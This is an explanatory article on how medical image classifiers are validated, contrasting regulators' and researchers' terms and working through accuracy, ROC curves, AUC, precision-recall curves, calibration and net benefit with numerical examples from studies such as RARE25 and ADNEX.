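# Validating medical image classifiers: the limits of accuracy and AUC, and what tests of clinical concepts add

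## What a medical image classifier does and what validating it means

A medical image classifier is a computer program that takes an image of a patient, such as a photograph of the retina, a chest X-ray or a close-up of a mole, and returns a score for each diagnosis or finding on a fixed list. Hospitals use them to move urgent scans to the front of the queue, flag suspicious spots for a radiologist, or help decide who should see a specialist. Before anyone relies on the scores, someone has to show that they are trustworthy, usually by running the classifier on images with known answers and reporting how often it is right. This test is easy to run, but it is harder to work out what it proves, and people who write about validation do not agree on terms for what it might prove.

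### From image to score to call

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which pass that grid through many layers of multiplication and addition. Training gradually adjusts the multipliers, called weights, on labelled images until the network's outputs agree well with the labels. The last layer typically gives one number z for each diagnosis or finding, and the function 1/(1 + e^−z) converts it to a score between 0 and 1. *Concept-Centric Visual Turing Tests for Method Validation* (Fountoukidou and Sznitman, 2019) describes the classifier as a function f that takes an image and a yes/no question about it and gives the probability that the answer is yes. However, the score may not be an accurate probability, because the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that eight in ten images with a score of 0.8 show the disease.

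A clinic mostly needs a decision, so the manufacturer or the hospital picks an operating threshold, the score above which the output counts as positive. With a threshold of 0.5, a patient whose retinal image scores 0.62 is referred and one whose image scores 0.48 is not. The threshold is not part of the network and can be changed later. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, uses a thermometer as an example in its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026). The same model can give a temperature in degrees, a category (subnormal, normal or fever), or a positive or negative result for fever, and each kind of output needs its own kind of evaluation.

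### Counting against a reference standard

To find out how good the calls are, developers run the classifier on a test set, a collection of images that played no part in training. They compare each call with a reference standard: the best available answer for that patient, such as a biopsy result or the verdict of an expert panel. Every case then falls into one of four groups. Here is an invented test set of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, with the threshold at 0.5:

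| | Reference standard: disease | Reference standard: no disease |
|---|---|---|
| Score above threshold | 90 true positives (TP) | 90 false positives (FP) |
| Score at or below threshold | 10 false negatives (FN) | 810 true negatives (TN) |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that get a positive call, TP/(TP + FN), here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that get a negative call, TN/(TN + FP), here 810 out of 900, also 90%. Prevalence is the share of the examined patients who have the disease, here 10%, and does not depend on the classifier.

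Lowering the threshold to 0.3 might bring six more diseased patients and 90 more healthy ones above it. Sensitivity would then rise to 96% and specificity would drop to 80%, with no change to the network's weights. A clinician therefore learns very little from sensitivity without the matching specificity, because any classifier can reach 100% sensitivity if the threshold is set so low that every patient counts as positive.

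Mistakes in the reference standard also cause errors in the counts. If the expert panel overlooks a lesion and the classifier detects it, the result is counted as a false positive. IMDRF's principles of good practice therefore include reference standards that are fit for purpose, as well as test sets independent of the training data and data representative of the intended patients. Data can easily become unrepresentative. For example, a researcher who gathers 500 photographs of diseased retinas and 500 of healthy ones has fixed the prevalence at 50%, whatever it may be in the clinic.

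A validation result also depends on whether one counts voxels (three-dimensional pixels) or lesions. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which scoring a scan voxel by voxel yields near-perfect sensitivity, while scoring it lesion by lesion reveals that the program missed some lesions altogether. A large lesion can hold most of the diseased voxels, so finding it can keep the voxel score high even when the program misses several small lesions that still matter to the patient.

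Researchers have combined the four counts, and other measurements, into many different metrics. Reinke and colleagues found 97 in about 15 years of biomedical image competitions. Of the 138 competitions they examined from 2018 to 2022, 24% based their choice of metric on common practice in the community. Metric names are also used inconsistently. In 2018, a widely known competition on outlining cells introduced a new "mean average precision" that replaced the usual formula for precision, TP/(TP + FP), with TP/(TP + FP + FN). That formula was already called intersection over union, but influential later papers adopted the wrong name.

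### Three things to establish, and too many names for them

People who build AI systems often use "validation" to mean tuning a model or curating its data, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses it to mean confirming that a device consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. The FDA noted this difference in draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025) and RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Developers may therefore describe a model as validated without any evidence that it meets the requirements of its intended use.

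Even in that sense, validating a classifier means establishing three separate things. An example is a classifier that screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina.

Analytical validation checks whether the software computes its output correctly. For example, the same photograph should get the same score on every machine, a file from a supported camera should decode properly, and the left eye's result should be saved to the left eye's record. Clinical validity is whether high scores go with retinopathy and low scores with its absence in the patients who will come for screening. Clinical utility is whether using the classifier leaves those patients better off or helps their doctors make better decisions.

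None of these guarantees the next. A program can reproduce the same wrong score every time. A classifier that recognises a disease every time does not help patients if their doctors would have spotted it anyway, or if the result arrives after the decision. Navarro-Ballester (2026), in *Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology*, likewise argues that greater sensitivity does not mean better care if the patient's management stays the same. A test set with its four counts can provide evidence of clinical validity if the images resemble those of the intended patients, but showing clinical utility requires comparing care with the classifier to care without it.

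This division comes from laboratory medicine. The glossary in the Institute of Medicine's *Policy Issues in the Development of Personalized Medicine in Oncology* (2010) defines analytical validity as a test's accuracy in detecting the specific entity it targets, with the caveat that this accuracy does not imply clinical significance. A glossary from the National Academies, the US advisory body to which the Institute belonged, defines clinical validity as a test's accuracy for a specific clinical purpose. It defines clinical utility as evidence that the test improves outcomes and adds value compared with managing the patient without it.

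Device regulators have a three-part scheme of their own, from IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017), which covers the clinical evaluation of software with a medical purpose. Every such product needs all three parts:

- Valid clinical association: the link between the software's output and the targeted condition is clinically accepted or well founded. A manufacturer can rely on guidelines and published research or produce new evidence.
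- Analytical validation: the software correctly processes its input and generates accurate, reliable and precise output.
- Clinical validation: use of that output achieves the intended purpose in the target population, in the context of clinical care.

The scheme has spread widely. In a status report of September 2026, IMDRF (2026) lists eight authorities that say they follow it in full, including the European Union and the United States. But in January of that year the FDA had withdrawn its own guidance adopting the scheme, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026).

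At first sight the regulators' three parts are analytical validation, clinical validity and clinical utility in a different order. They are not. Valid clinical association is mostly a matter of medical knowledge. That hard exudates, small yellow deposits in the retina, point to diabetic retinopathy was settled long before anyone trained a network to find them, and a worthless classifier can borrow the association as easily as a good one. (The full definition adds that the output must correspond accurately to the condition "in the real world", which drifts towards clinical validity.)

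Analytical validation includes checking accuracy, which for a medical image classifier overlaps with testing clinical validity. An engineer can check a thermometer against a better one in a water bath, without a patient. The only way to check the accuracy of a classifier that outputs "melanoma" is to compare its outputs with biopsies or some other reference standard, and that is already a test of clinical validity. IMDRF's suggested sources of evidence for analytical validation include curated databases and previously collected patient data, and an ordinary test set fits that description.

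Clinical validation fits worst. IMDRF's definition requires the output to be clinically meaningful, which means having a positive impact on the health of an individual or a population, and that is clinical utility. Yet its examples of suitable measures begin with sensitivity and specificity, neither of which measures what happens to patients after the classifier's call. The list also includes an outcome measure, the number needed to treat, which is the number of patients who must receive a treatment for one of them to benefit. But a manufacturer could report only sensitivity and specificity as clinical validation, without having shown that any patient benefited.

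Other sources draw these lines differently. In the glossary of the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), sensitivity and specificity belong to analytical validation, which expressly does not cover usefulness. The glossary defines clinical utility as either a net improvement in health outcome or useful information about diagnosis, treatment, management or prevention, so a test can have clinical utility without improving outcomes. Navarro-Ballester distinguishes technical, workflow and clinical validity, and uses "clinical validity" for effects on outcomes and management, which the National Academies would call clinical utility.

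| | Software computes correctly | Output matches the condition | Use helps patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Medicine and National Academies | analytical validity | clinical validity | clinical utility |
| FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group | analytical validation | analytical validation (sensitivity, specificity) and clinical validation | clinical utility |
| IMDRF, 2017 | analytical validation | parts of all three | clinical validation, by its definition |
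| Navarro-Ballester | no separate term | technical validity | workflow validity (efficiency) and clinical validity (outcomes) |

So a sensitivity of 90% can be called analytical, clinical or technical evidence, depending on whose vocabulary is used. It is more useful to ignore a study's label and look at what its investigators compared with what. Navarro-Ballester judges, in a perspective article and without a systematic count, that most studies stop at measuring performance on a prepared dataset.

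The newer draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) distinguishes more clearly between external validation of the model, which tests whether performance carries over to data from outside the training environment, and clinical evaluation of the whole device, which includes the user and the workflow. Whether a measured performance, such as a given sensitivity, is good enough depends on how serious the disease is, whether an earlier screening or a later confirmatory test would catch the errors, and whether treatment can follow without further review by a clinician.

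### Clinical concepts and the claim of 2019

Clinicians usually reach a diagnosis through clinical concepts, which are findings or structures that they can see in the image, name and rely on. Hard exudates, for example, are deposits left by leaking blood vessels. An eye doctor who sees them in a diabetic patient has a reason to suspect retinopathy and can point to it. A classifier might give the same photograph a score of 0.9 without using the exudates at all. Both calls are correct, and both count as true positives.

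Fountoukidou and Sznitman argued that metrics that reduce a method's performance to a single number or a curve give only limited insight, while clinical practice demands thorough validation that "such crude characterizations miss". They proposed asking the classifier yes/no questions about clinical concepts instead. IMDRF's draft of April 2026 still includes accuracy, precision, recall (another name for sensitivity) and the area under the ROC curve among its examples of common metrics.

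Reinke and colleagues support the first half of the claim. They contrast image analysis with athletics, where a runner's time is exactly what everyone wants to know. An image classifier's performance has many aspects, and a metric that suits one clinical task may be useless for another. But Fountoukidou and Sznitman make their claim to motivate a new method, and their experiments mainly concern how to choose the questions. Their method still counts true and false positives and negatives, but separately for each concept, and adding these counts across concepts gives the usual totals. Their complaint is therefore about the information lost when the counts are added together, not about counting itself.

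The first step in testing the claim is to work out mathematically what accuracy, the ROC curve (sensitivity plotted against the false positive rate as the threshold moves) and the area under that curve (AUC) measure, and which clinically important differences leave them unchanged. The second is to find out by experiment whether tests of clinical concepts reveal faults in classifiers that score well, and how often those tests mislead. Neither step can show whether patients benefit. That evidence has to come from studies of clinicians using the classifier, from trials, and from monitoring after it enters use.

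## What accuracy, the ROC curve and AUC measure and what they leave out

Accuracy is the share of all classifications that are correct, (TP + TN)/(TP + TN + FP + FN). In the invented test set of 1,000 patients, the classifier gets 90 + 810 = 900 right, so its accuracy is 90%. A program that ignored the images and classified everyone as healthy would also reach 90%, because 900 of the patients are healthy.

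Accuracy depends on how common the disease is, because accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence). Accuracy gets closer to specificity as the disease gets rarer. At 1% prevalence, a classifier that labels every patient healthy is 99% accurate but detects no cases of the disease.

The same effect occurs in real results. The RARE25 competition asked teams to detect neoplasia (here, early cancerous change) in endoscope images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the lower gullet that raises cancer risk. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports that one team's model was 97.25% accurate on images held back from training. But only about 5% of the competition's training images showed neoplasia, so calling every image normal would have been about 95% accurate. The model found 66% of the neoplasia.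 At the lower threshold needed to find 90%, only 9% of its positive calls were correct.

Accuracy also gives a missed cancer and a false alarm the same weight. Calling a patient with a 20% chance of cancer healthy maximizes expected accuracy, because the call is right four times in five, but few doctors would send that patient home. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) therefore classes accuracy as an "improper" measure at most thresholds that a clinic would use, meaning that a model with wrong probabilities can score higher than one with the right ones.

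### Building a ROC curve from nine cases

Accuracy describes a classifier at one operating threshold. The ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic, a name from signal detection theory) covers all of them. To draw it, sort the test cases from the highest score to the lowest, then lower the threshold past one case at a time and record the sensitivity and the false positive rate, which is 1 − specificity. Here are four diseased and five healthy cases with invented scores:

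| Threshold just below | Case that turns positive | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | diseased | 25% | 0% |
| 0.80 | diseased | 50% | 0% |
| 0.70 | healthy | 50% | 20% |
| 0.60 | diseased | 75% | 20% |
| 0.40 | healthy | 75% | 40% |
| 0.35 | diseased | 100% | 40% |
| 0.30 | healthy | 100% | 60% |
| 0.20 | healthy | 100% | 80% |
| 0.10 | healthy | 100% | 100% |

The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where no case is classified as positive. Each diseased case moves it up by a quarter and each healthy case moves it right by a fifth, until it reaches the top right corner, where every case is classified as positive. A perfect classifier's curve would go straight up and then straight across. Random scores would, on average, give the diagonal.

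The area under this curve, the AUC, consists of five columns, one for each healthy case, each 0.2 wide. A column's height is the sensitivity at that point on the curve, which is the share of diseased cases that score higher than the column's healthy case. The five heights are 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, so the area is 0.2 × 4.25 = 0.85.

Now forget the curve and count pairs. Four diseased and five healthy cases make 20 pairs, and in 17 of them the diseased case has the higher score. 17/20 is again 0.85. The two numbers must agree, because averaging "the share of diseased cases that score higher" over all the healthy cases is just a way of counting the pairs. With m diseased cases scoring x₁ … xₘ and n healthy cases scoring y₁ … yₙ, the general formula is

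AUC = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ S(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where S is 1 if xᵢ is higher than yⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 if xᵢ is lower. Ties count half because a diseased and a healthy case with the same score turn positive together, and the curve then cuts diagonally across the column. AUC is therefore the chance that a random diseased case scores above a random healthy one, with ties split evenly. It is not the share of patients who get the right diagnosis.

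Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, introduced radiologists to the interpretation of AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal image is rated higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counted as half. In their example, one reader rated CT images from 109 patients with neurological problems on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The 51 abnormal and 58 normal images make 2,958 pairs. Counting one for each pair in which the abnormal image was rated higher and half for each tie gives 2,642, or an AUC of 0.893. This calculation assumes nothing about how the ratings are distributed, but a five-point scale produces many ties and tends to give a slightly low AUC. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings had an area of 0.911.

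### What AUC is good for

Researchers can use AUC to compare two classifiers before choosing a threshold or even a clinical use. Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015) criticize the measure in *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, but they still consider it useful in the early stages of assessing a test.

AUC also stays the same when only the prevalence changes. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the classifier labels positive, and the false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom it labels positive. Doubling the number of healthy patients therefore changes neither, as long as the added patients resemble the existing ones. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) confirmed this by simulation in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They created three classifiers of different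 skill and tested each on 10,000 cases, with positive-to-negative ratios of 1:1, 1:9 and 1:99, repeating each test 1,000 times. Each classifier's median AUC was the same at all three ratios.

The proviso matters because the simulation always drew the healthy cases from the same distribution of scores, whereas hospitals differ in more than prevalence. One RARE25 team's model had a mean AUC of 0.95 on held-back parts of the training images, which came from two Dutch centres, but only 0.77 on the competition's separate development set.

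AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so calibration, meaning whether the probabilities are right, needs a separate test. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and had an AUC of 0.91 in their data. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below any sensible threshold for extensive surgery.

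### The same AUC at 50% and at 1% prevalence

A doctor with a positive result in hand wants to know how likely it is to be right. The share of positive calls that are right is the positive predictive value, or precision. It depends on prevalence:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

For a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, examining 10,000 patients gives these results:

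| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | Positive calls that are right | Accuracy | Accuracy of calling everyone healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% | 90% | 99% |

The classifier and its AUC are the same in every row, but its positive predictive value changes with prevalence. In a research collection with equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients, nine in ten positive results are correct, but in a screening programme at 1% prevalence only one in twelve is. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2021) warns against applying a predictive value from one population to another without correcting for prevalence.

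The RARE25 organisers applied this correction by resampling the test images to one image with neoplasia for every 100 without. Under these conditions, one team's ensemble of ten models had an AUC of 0.83 in the development phase, and 1.5% of its positive calls were right at 90% sensitivity. Calling every image positive would have been right about 1% of the time. On the full dataset, without resampling, the ensemble's AUC was 0.82 and 16% of its positive calls were right. The positive predictive value therefore differed about elevenfold between the two datasets, while the AUC was almost the same.

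### Two tests with an AUC of 0.80

Two hypothetical tests answer only yes or no. Test A has a sensitivity of 65% and a false positive rate of 5%. Test B has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 35%.

A yes/no test has a single point on the ROC plot, and straight lines join it to the two corners. The area under those lines is (1 + sensitivity − false positive rate)/2. That gives (1 + 0.65 − 0.05)/2 = 0.80 for A and (1 + 0.95 − 0.35)/2 = 0.80 for B. (The formula is also the average of sensitivity and specificity, which goes by the name of balanced accuracy.) Here is what each test would do among 10,000 people at 1% prevalence:

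| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cancers found, out of 100 | 65 | 95 |
| False alarms, out of 9,900 healthy people | 495 | 3,465 |
| Positive calls that are right | 11.6% | 2.7% |

B finds 30 more cancers than A but raises 2,970 more false alarms, or 99 for each extra cancer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a false alarm leads to. Halligan and colleagues cite research in which patients and healthcare professionals would accept 2,250 false positives for one more colorectal cancer found by screening, and in which women would accept 500 for one more breast cancer found by mammography. At either rate, B is clearly the better test. If a positive call led straight to major surgery, far fewer false positives would be acceptable. The threshold that Van Calster and colleagues describe as often recommended for ADNEX means accepting at most nine needless extensive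 operations for each malignant tumour that gets one. At that rate, A is better. An AUC of 0.80 is therefore not enough to choose between them, and Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no value of AUC is high enough to make a model "useful".

A and B could be the same classifier at two thresholds. Its ROC curve would then run through both points, and its AUC would be 0.89. Reducing a score to yes or no before computing AUC therefore makes a classifier look worse than it is.

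### What the whole curve keeps

The ROC curve is more informative here than the area under it. A and B are different points on the plot, so readers can see how much specificity falls as sensitivity rises. But the curve leaves out three things that a clinic needs.

An ROC curve plots only sensitivity and the false positive rate, not the threshold that produced them, so a point at 65% sensitivity may belong to a threshold of 0.5 or of 0.02. This matters when software ships with a default threshold. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* covers models that predict from tissue slides whether a tumour is positive for HER2, a protein that guides treatment. Their AUCs were 0.71 to 0.74, but at the default threshold they detected only 7% to 8% of the positive slides. Outside imaging, *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*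 reports a model with an AUC of 0.928 that identified only 37% of the hospitalised COVID-19 patients who would need dialysis. A lower threshold might fix this in either case, but a curve without marked thresholds doesn't show that the one in use is too high.

The ROC curve also leaves out prevalence. At one point on a simulated curve from Richardson and colleagues, 87% of positive calls are correct when there are nine negatives per positive, but only 39% are correct when there are 99. The curve also doesn't show how much harm each type of error does, which determined the choice between A and B. Net benefit is a measure that includes both prevalence and the harm from errors.

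ROC curves drawn from human readers can also depend heavily on extrapolation. Halligan and colleagues had to use AUC as the main outcome of a study in which radiologists looked for polyps on CT scans of the bowel, because they were seeking FDA approval. Without software assistance, the radiologists gave false-positive scores to a median of two of the 107 patients. Their curves therefore stopped near the left edge of the plot, and the researchers had to use a statistical model to extend them. Most of the area under the curves came from a region with no data and no threshold that anyone would use. A classifier's curve doesn't have this gap because the classifier gives every image a score.

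### The dispute over precision-recall curves

When a disease is rare, many researchers use a precision-recall curve instead of a ROC curve. It plots precision (the positive predictive value) against recall (sensitivity) as the threshold changes. The area under it, AUPRC, is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, whereas the area under their ROC curve is 0.5.

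*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) supports its claim with an example classifier tested on 20 cases. With 10 positives and 10 negatives, the classifier's sensitivity, specificity, accuracy and precision are all 0.6. With 5 positives and 15 negatives, the first three are still 0.6, but precision falls to 0.33. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that when positives are rare, people looking at a ROC plot misread specificity and expect too much of a classifier. The preference for precision-recall plots has spread widely. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) describes a system for reading 3D scans whose developers chose the version of their classifier with the highest area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) because many abnormalities are rare.

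Opponents of this advice accept the arithmetic but reject the conclusion. Richardson and colleagues trace the advice to a paper by Davis and Goadrich, who remarked in passing, without demonstrating it, that ROC curves can look too optimistic on skewed data. They argue that the ROC curve describes the classifier itself, whereas the precision-recall curve also depends on the prevalence in the dataset. The nine cases above have an average precision of 0.85, about the same as their AUC. Adding nine copies of each healthy case, with the same scores, would leave the AUC at 0.85 but lower the average precision to 0.60.

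McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) weight mistakes differently. AUC equals 1 minus the average false positive rate when each diseased case's score is used as the threshold. AUPRC has a similar formula, but it divides each false positive rate by the share of all cases scoring above that threshold. Because few cases have very high scores, AUPRC penalises mistakes among them most.

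Two neighbouring pairs among the nine cases are in the wrong order. The healthy case at 0.70 is just above a diseased one at 0.60, and the healthy case at 0.40 is just above a diseased one at 0.35. Swapping either pair raises AUC from 0.85 to 0.90, but average precision rises to 0.92 with the upper swap and only to 0.89 with the lower. A screening service that must not miss anyone gains only from the lower swap, which lets it find all four diseased patients with one false alarm instead of two. McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUC for early cancer screening and would reserve AUPRC for tasks where false positives are worse than misses, such as picking a few candidate molecules for expensive experiments. They also prove that, under certain conditions, choosing models by AUPRC favours groups of patients in whom the disease is more common.

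The opposite advice is common, but papers often repeat it without a source that supports it. McDermott and colleagues searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 claiming that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

Their advice on screening is less well supported than their mathematics. Halligan and colleagues argue that a better screening test must raise sensitivity at high specificity, because otherwise there are too many false alarms. This suggests that the high-scoring end of the ranking matters most. But which end matters depends on how many false alarms the screening programme can tolerate, and neither the area under the ROC curve nor AUPRC takes that number into account. AUPRC also covers all thresholds, so it does not solve the problem of the default threshold either. The more useful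 half of the HER2 benchmark's advice is to also report precision at the chosen operating point.

According to *Resolving power* (2023), a comparison of such metrics, the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves can rank two classifiers differently only if the classifiers' curves cross. The paper also reports that precision-recall curves are imprecise when samples are small and positives are rare, which is the situation that prompts people to use them. One RARE25 team saw precision at 90% sensitivity vary substantially from one part of its data to another, because the training set had only 158 images of neoplasia.

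### Partial AUC

Another response is to keep the ROC curve but measure only part of it. Partial AUC is the area under the curve over a chosen range, such as false positive rates up to 10%. Richardson and colleagues simulated two classifiers whose curves cross, one better among the highest scores and the other better among lower scores. The full AUC did not distinguish them, but the partial AUC up to 10% did, and unlike AUPRC it stayed constant as the prevalence changed.

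But the range chosen for partial AUC can determine which test scores higher. Over false positive rates up to 10%, the lines for test A have an average sensitivity of 49% and those for test B only 14%. If the range is instead all sensitivities above 90%, B scores higher. Partial AUC also can't be read simply as the chance of ranking a random pair correctly. Van Calster and colleagues object that such limits have no basis in decision theory. Requiring at least 90% sensitivity can bring too many false alarms, depending on the specificity and the prevalence. The objection applies equally to the RARE25 organisers' precision at 90% sensitivity, although a clinic can at least see from that figure what share of the alarms would be real.

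### What the Metrics Reloaded group recommends

The most organised attempt to bring order to these choices is Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics Reloaded*. A consortium of 73 experts worked through five workshops and nine surveys in a Delphi process, which repeats rounds of questions until a panel agrees. Users first describe their problem in a "fingerprint": how common each class is, whether some errors are worse than others, how reliable the reference standard is. A decision tree then leads from the fingerprint to a set of metrics. For a classifier that labels whole images, the tree has four steps:

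1. If there is a rule that turns scores into calls, choose one metric that covers all classes together. Where some confusions are worse than others, the group generally recommends expected cost, which gives each kind of error its own weight. Otherwise accuracy, balanced accuracy or a correlation coefficient may do, depending mainly on prevalence.
2. With such a rule in place, add a metric for each class separately, because an overall figure can hide poor performance on one of them.
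3. Add a metric that covers many thresholds. AUC is the default, and average precision can be more suitable when the classes are very unequal in size. (The text has "high class balance" at this point, evidently a slip for imbalance.)
4. If the probabilities themselves matter, add a measure of calibration.

The companion catalogue by Reinke and colleagues collects the pitfalls that the tree is meant to help users avoid. The 2021 version illustrates several that apply to whole-image classifiers, including rare classes, errors of unequal importance, predictive values not corrected for prevalence, and good ranking mistaken for good probabilities. Other pitfalls arise when applying a suitable metric, for instance when researchers pool results without accounting for some patients having contributed more images than others.

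Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a method for measuring whether one set of metrics is better than another, so the evidence for their recommendations is expert agreement. More than 75% of the panel had to approve each component, and disagreement on the final version never exceeded 7%. The experts no longer agree on every point. Van Calster and four other members of the consortium also wrote the 2024 guidance, which keeps AUC as an essential measure but rejects the area under the precision-recall curve, on the grounds that it leaves out true negatives and has no clear interpretation. The RARE25 organisers followed *Metrics Reloaded* and reported both measures.

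## What calibration, net benefit and confidence intervals repair

Many statisticians accept the criticism of AUC and answer it with better summary measures. A calibration plot shows whether the predicted probabilities match observed rates, which AUC does not measure. Net benefit accounts for prevalence and the harm of a false alarm, and a confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved a result. In the June 2026 editorial *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues ask for all three in place of a global AUC and point estimates alone. If these measures were enough, Fountoukidou and Sznitman's complaint about crude summaries would be much weaker.

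### Calibration and the calibration plot

A classifier is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often patients have the disease. For example, one in five of the patients it gives a 20% risk should have the disease. To draw a calibration plot, researchers sort the test patients by predicted probability and split them into about ten equal groups. For each group, they plot the average prediction on the horizontal axis and the share of patients with the disease on the vertical axis. The points lie on the diagonal if the predictions are correct, and above it if disease is more common than predicted. Because a group can contain patients with quite different predictions, researchers can draw a smoothed curve instead.

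Suppose a programming error halves every probability from a perfectly calibrated classifier:

| Original prediction | Prediction after halving | Patients who have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 80% |
| 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% |

The order of the patients, and so the AUC, stays the same, but disease is now twice as common as predicted in every row.

Good calibration isn't enough either. At 10% prevalence, a program that gives every patient a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated on average, but its AUC is 0.5 and it can't help doctors decide which patients to treat.

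Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, on 894 women whose data were not used to develop it. The model had a high AUC, but malignant tumours were 23% more common than it predicted, and its calibration curve showed that it underestimated risk across almost the whole range of predictions. A change in prevalence alone can cause such errors. If half the patients in a research collection are diseased, a prediction of 50% for a particular image may be correct there. In a clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, the correct prediction for the same image would be 1%, provided that images of each group, diseased and healthy, look the same in both places.

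Developers can often repair the probabilities without retraining the network. In logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, they convert each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), then multiply by one number and add another. They choose both numbers to fit patients with known outcomes. This keeps the order of the patients, and therefore the AUC, as long as the multiplier is positive. Only two of the 11 teams in the RARE25 competition reported an explicit recalibration step. Jaspers and colleagues report that one fitted its correction to 100 outside images and warned that the correction might fail at hospitals with different images.

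Even a perfect calibration plot shows only averages. If half the patients with a predicted risk of 20% have a true risk of 5% and the other half 35%, the group's point still lies on the diagonal. Van Calster and colleagues define strong calibration as predicted risks being correct for every combination of predictor values, which they consider unachievable in practice.

### Net benefit

Suppose a doctor would order a biopsy for any patient with a cancer risk above 5% and is undecided at exactly 5%. Among 100 patients at that risk, biopsies would find five cancers and be unnecessary for 95 people. Since the doctor is undecided, the benefit to the five must equal the harm to the 95. One unnecessary biopsy therefore counts 5/95, or 1/19, as much as one cancer found. If t is the risk at which the doctor would act, the general weight is t/(1 − t), and

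net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t),

where n is the number of patients examined. The reasoning also works in the other direction, from harms to a threshold. In an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure, so the doctor should act at risks above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%.

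Net benefit gives a way to choose between tests A and B, which both have an AUC of 0.80. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of them diseased, A finds 65 cases with 45 false alarms, and B finds 95 with 315. At a threshold probability of t = 5%, A's net benefit is 0.065 − 0.045/19 = 0.063 and B's is 0.095 − 0.315/19 = 0.078. B's result is equivalent to finding 78 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. At t = 20%, a false alarm counts a quarter as much as a case found, and A's net benefit is higher, at 0.054 against 0.016 for B.

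A decision curve plots net benefit against t. It normally includes two policies that need no test: acting on every patient, and acting on none, which always has a net benefit of zero. These are some points on the curves:

| t | False alarms accepted per case found | Act on everyone | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.078 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.000 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 20% | 4 | −0.125 | 0.054 | 0.016 |
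| 30% | 2⅓ | −0.286 | 0.046 | −0.040 |

The two tests tie at 10%, because B raises nine more false alarms than A for each extra case it finds. At 30%, B is worse than not testing at all. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labelling the vertical axis "benefit" and the horizontal axis "preference", because t expresses how someone weighs a missed disease against needless treatment. They would recommend a test with the highest benefit across a range of preferences. If doctors' thresholds ran from 5% to 20%, neither A nor B would have the highest benefit across the whole range.

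For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds between 5% and 40%, and the model had a higher net benefit than both default policies throughout that range. At 10%, its net benefit was 0.443, compared with 0.428 for extensive surgery on every woman. That difference is equivalent to sparing 13 in every 100 women a needless extensive operation without missing any malignant tumour. It looks small in units of net benefit because nearly half the women had malignant tumours and, at this threshold, a needless operation counts a ninth as much as a cancer treated.

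When a classifier outputs probabilities, t determines both the weight of a false alarm and which patients count as positive, so miscalibration lowers net benefit. If the probabilities are half what they should be, a doctor who means to act above 20% will act only above a true risk of 40%. Expected cost also weights the two kinds of error, but researchers calculate it at the threshold that minimizes it, so halving every probability leaves it unchanged. Expected cost therefore shows what a hospital could achieve by adjusting the threshold, while net benefit shows what happens if the hospital takes the probabilities at face value.

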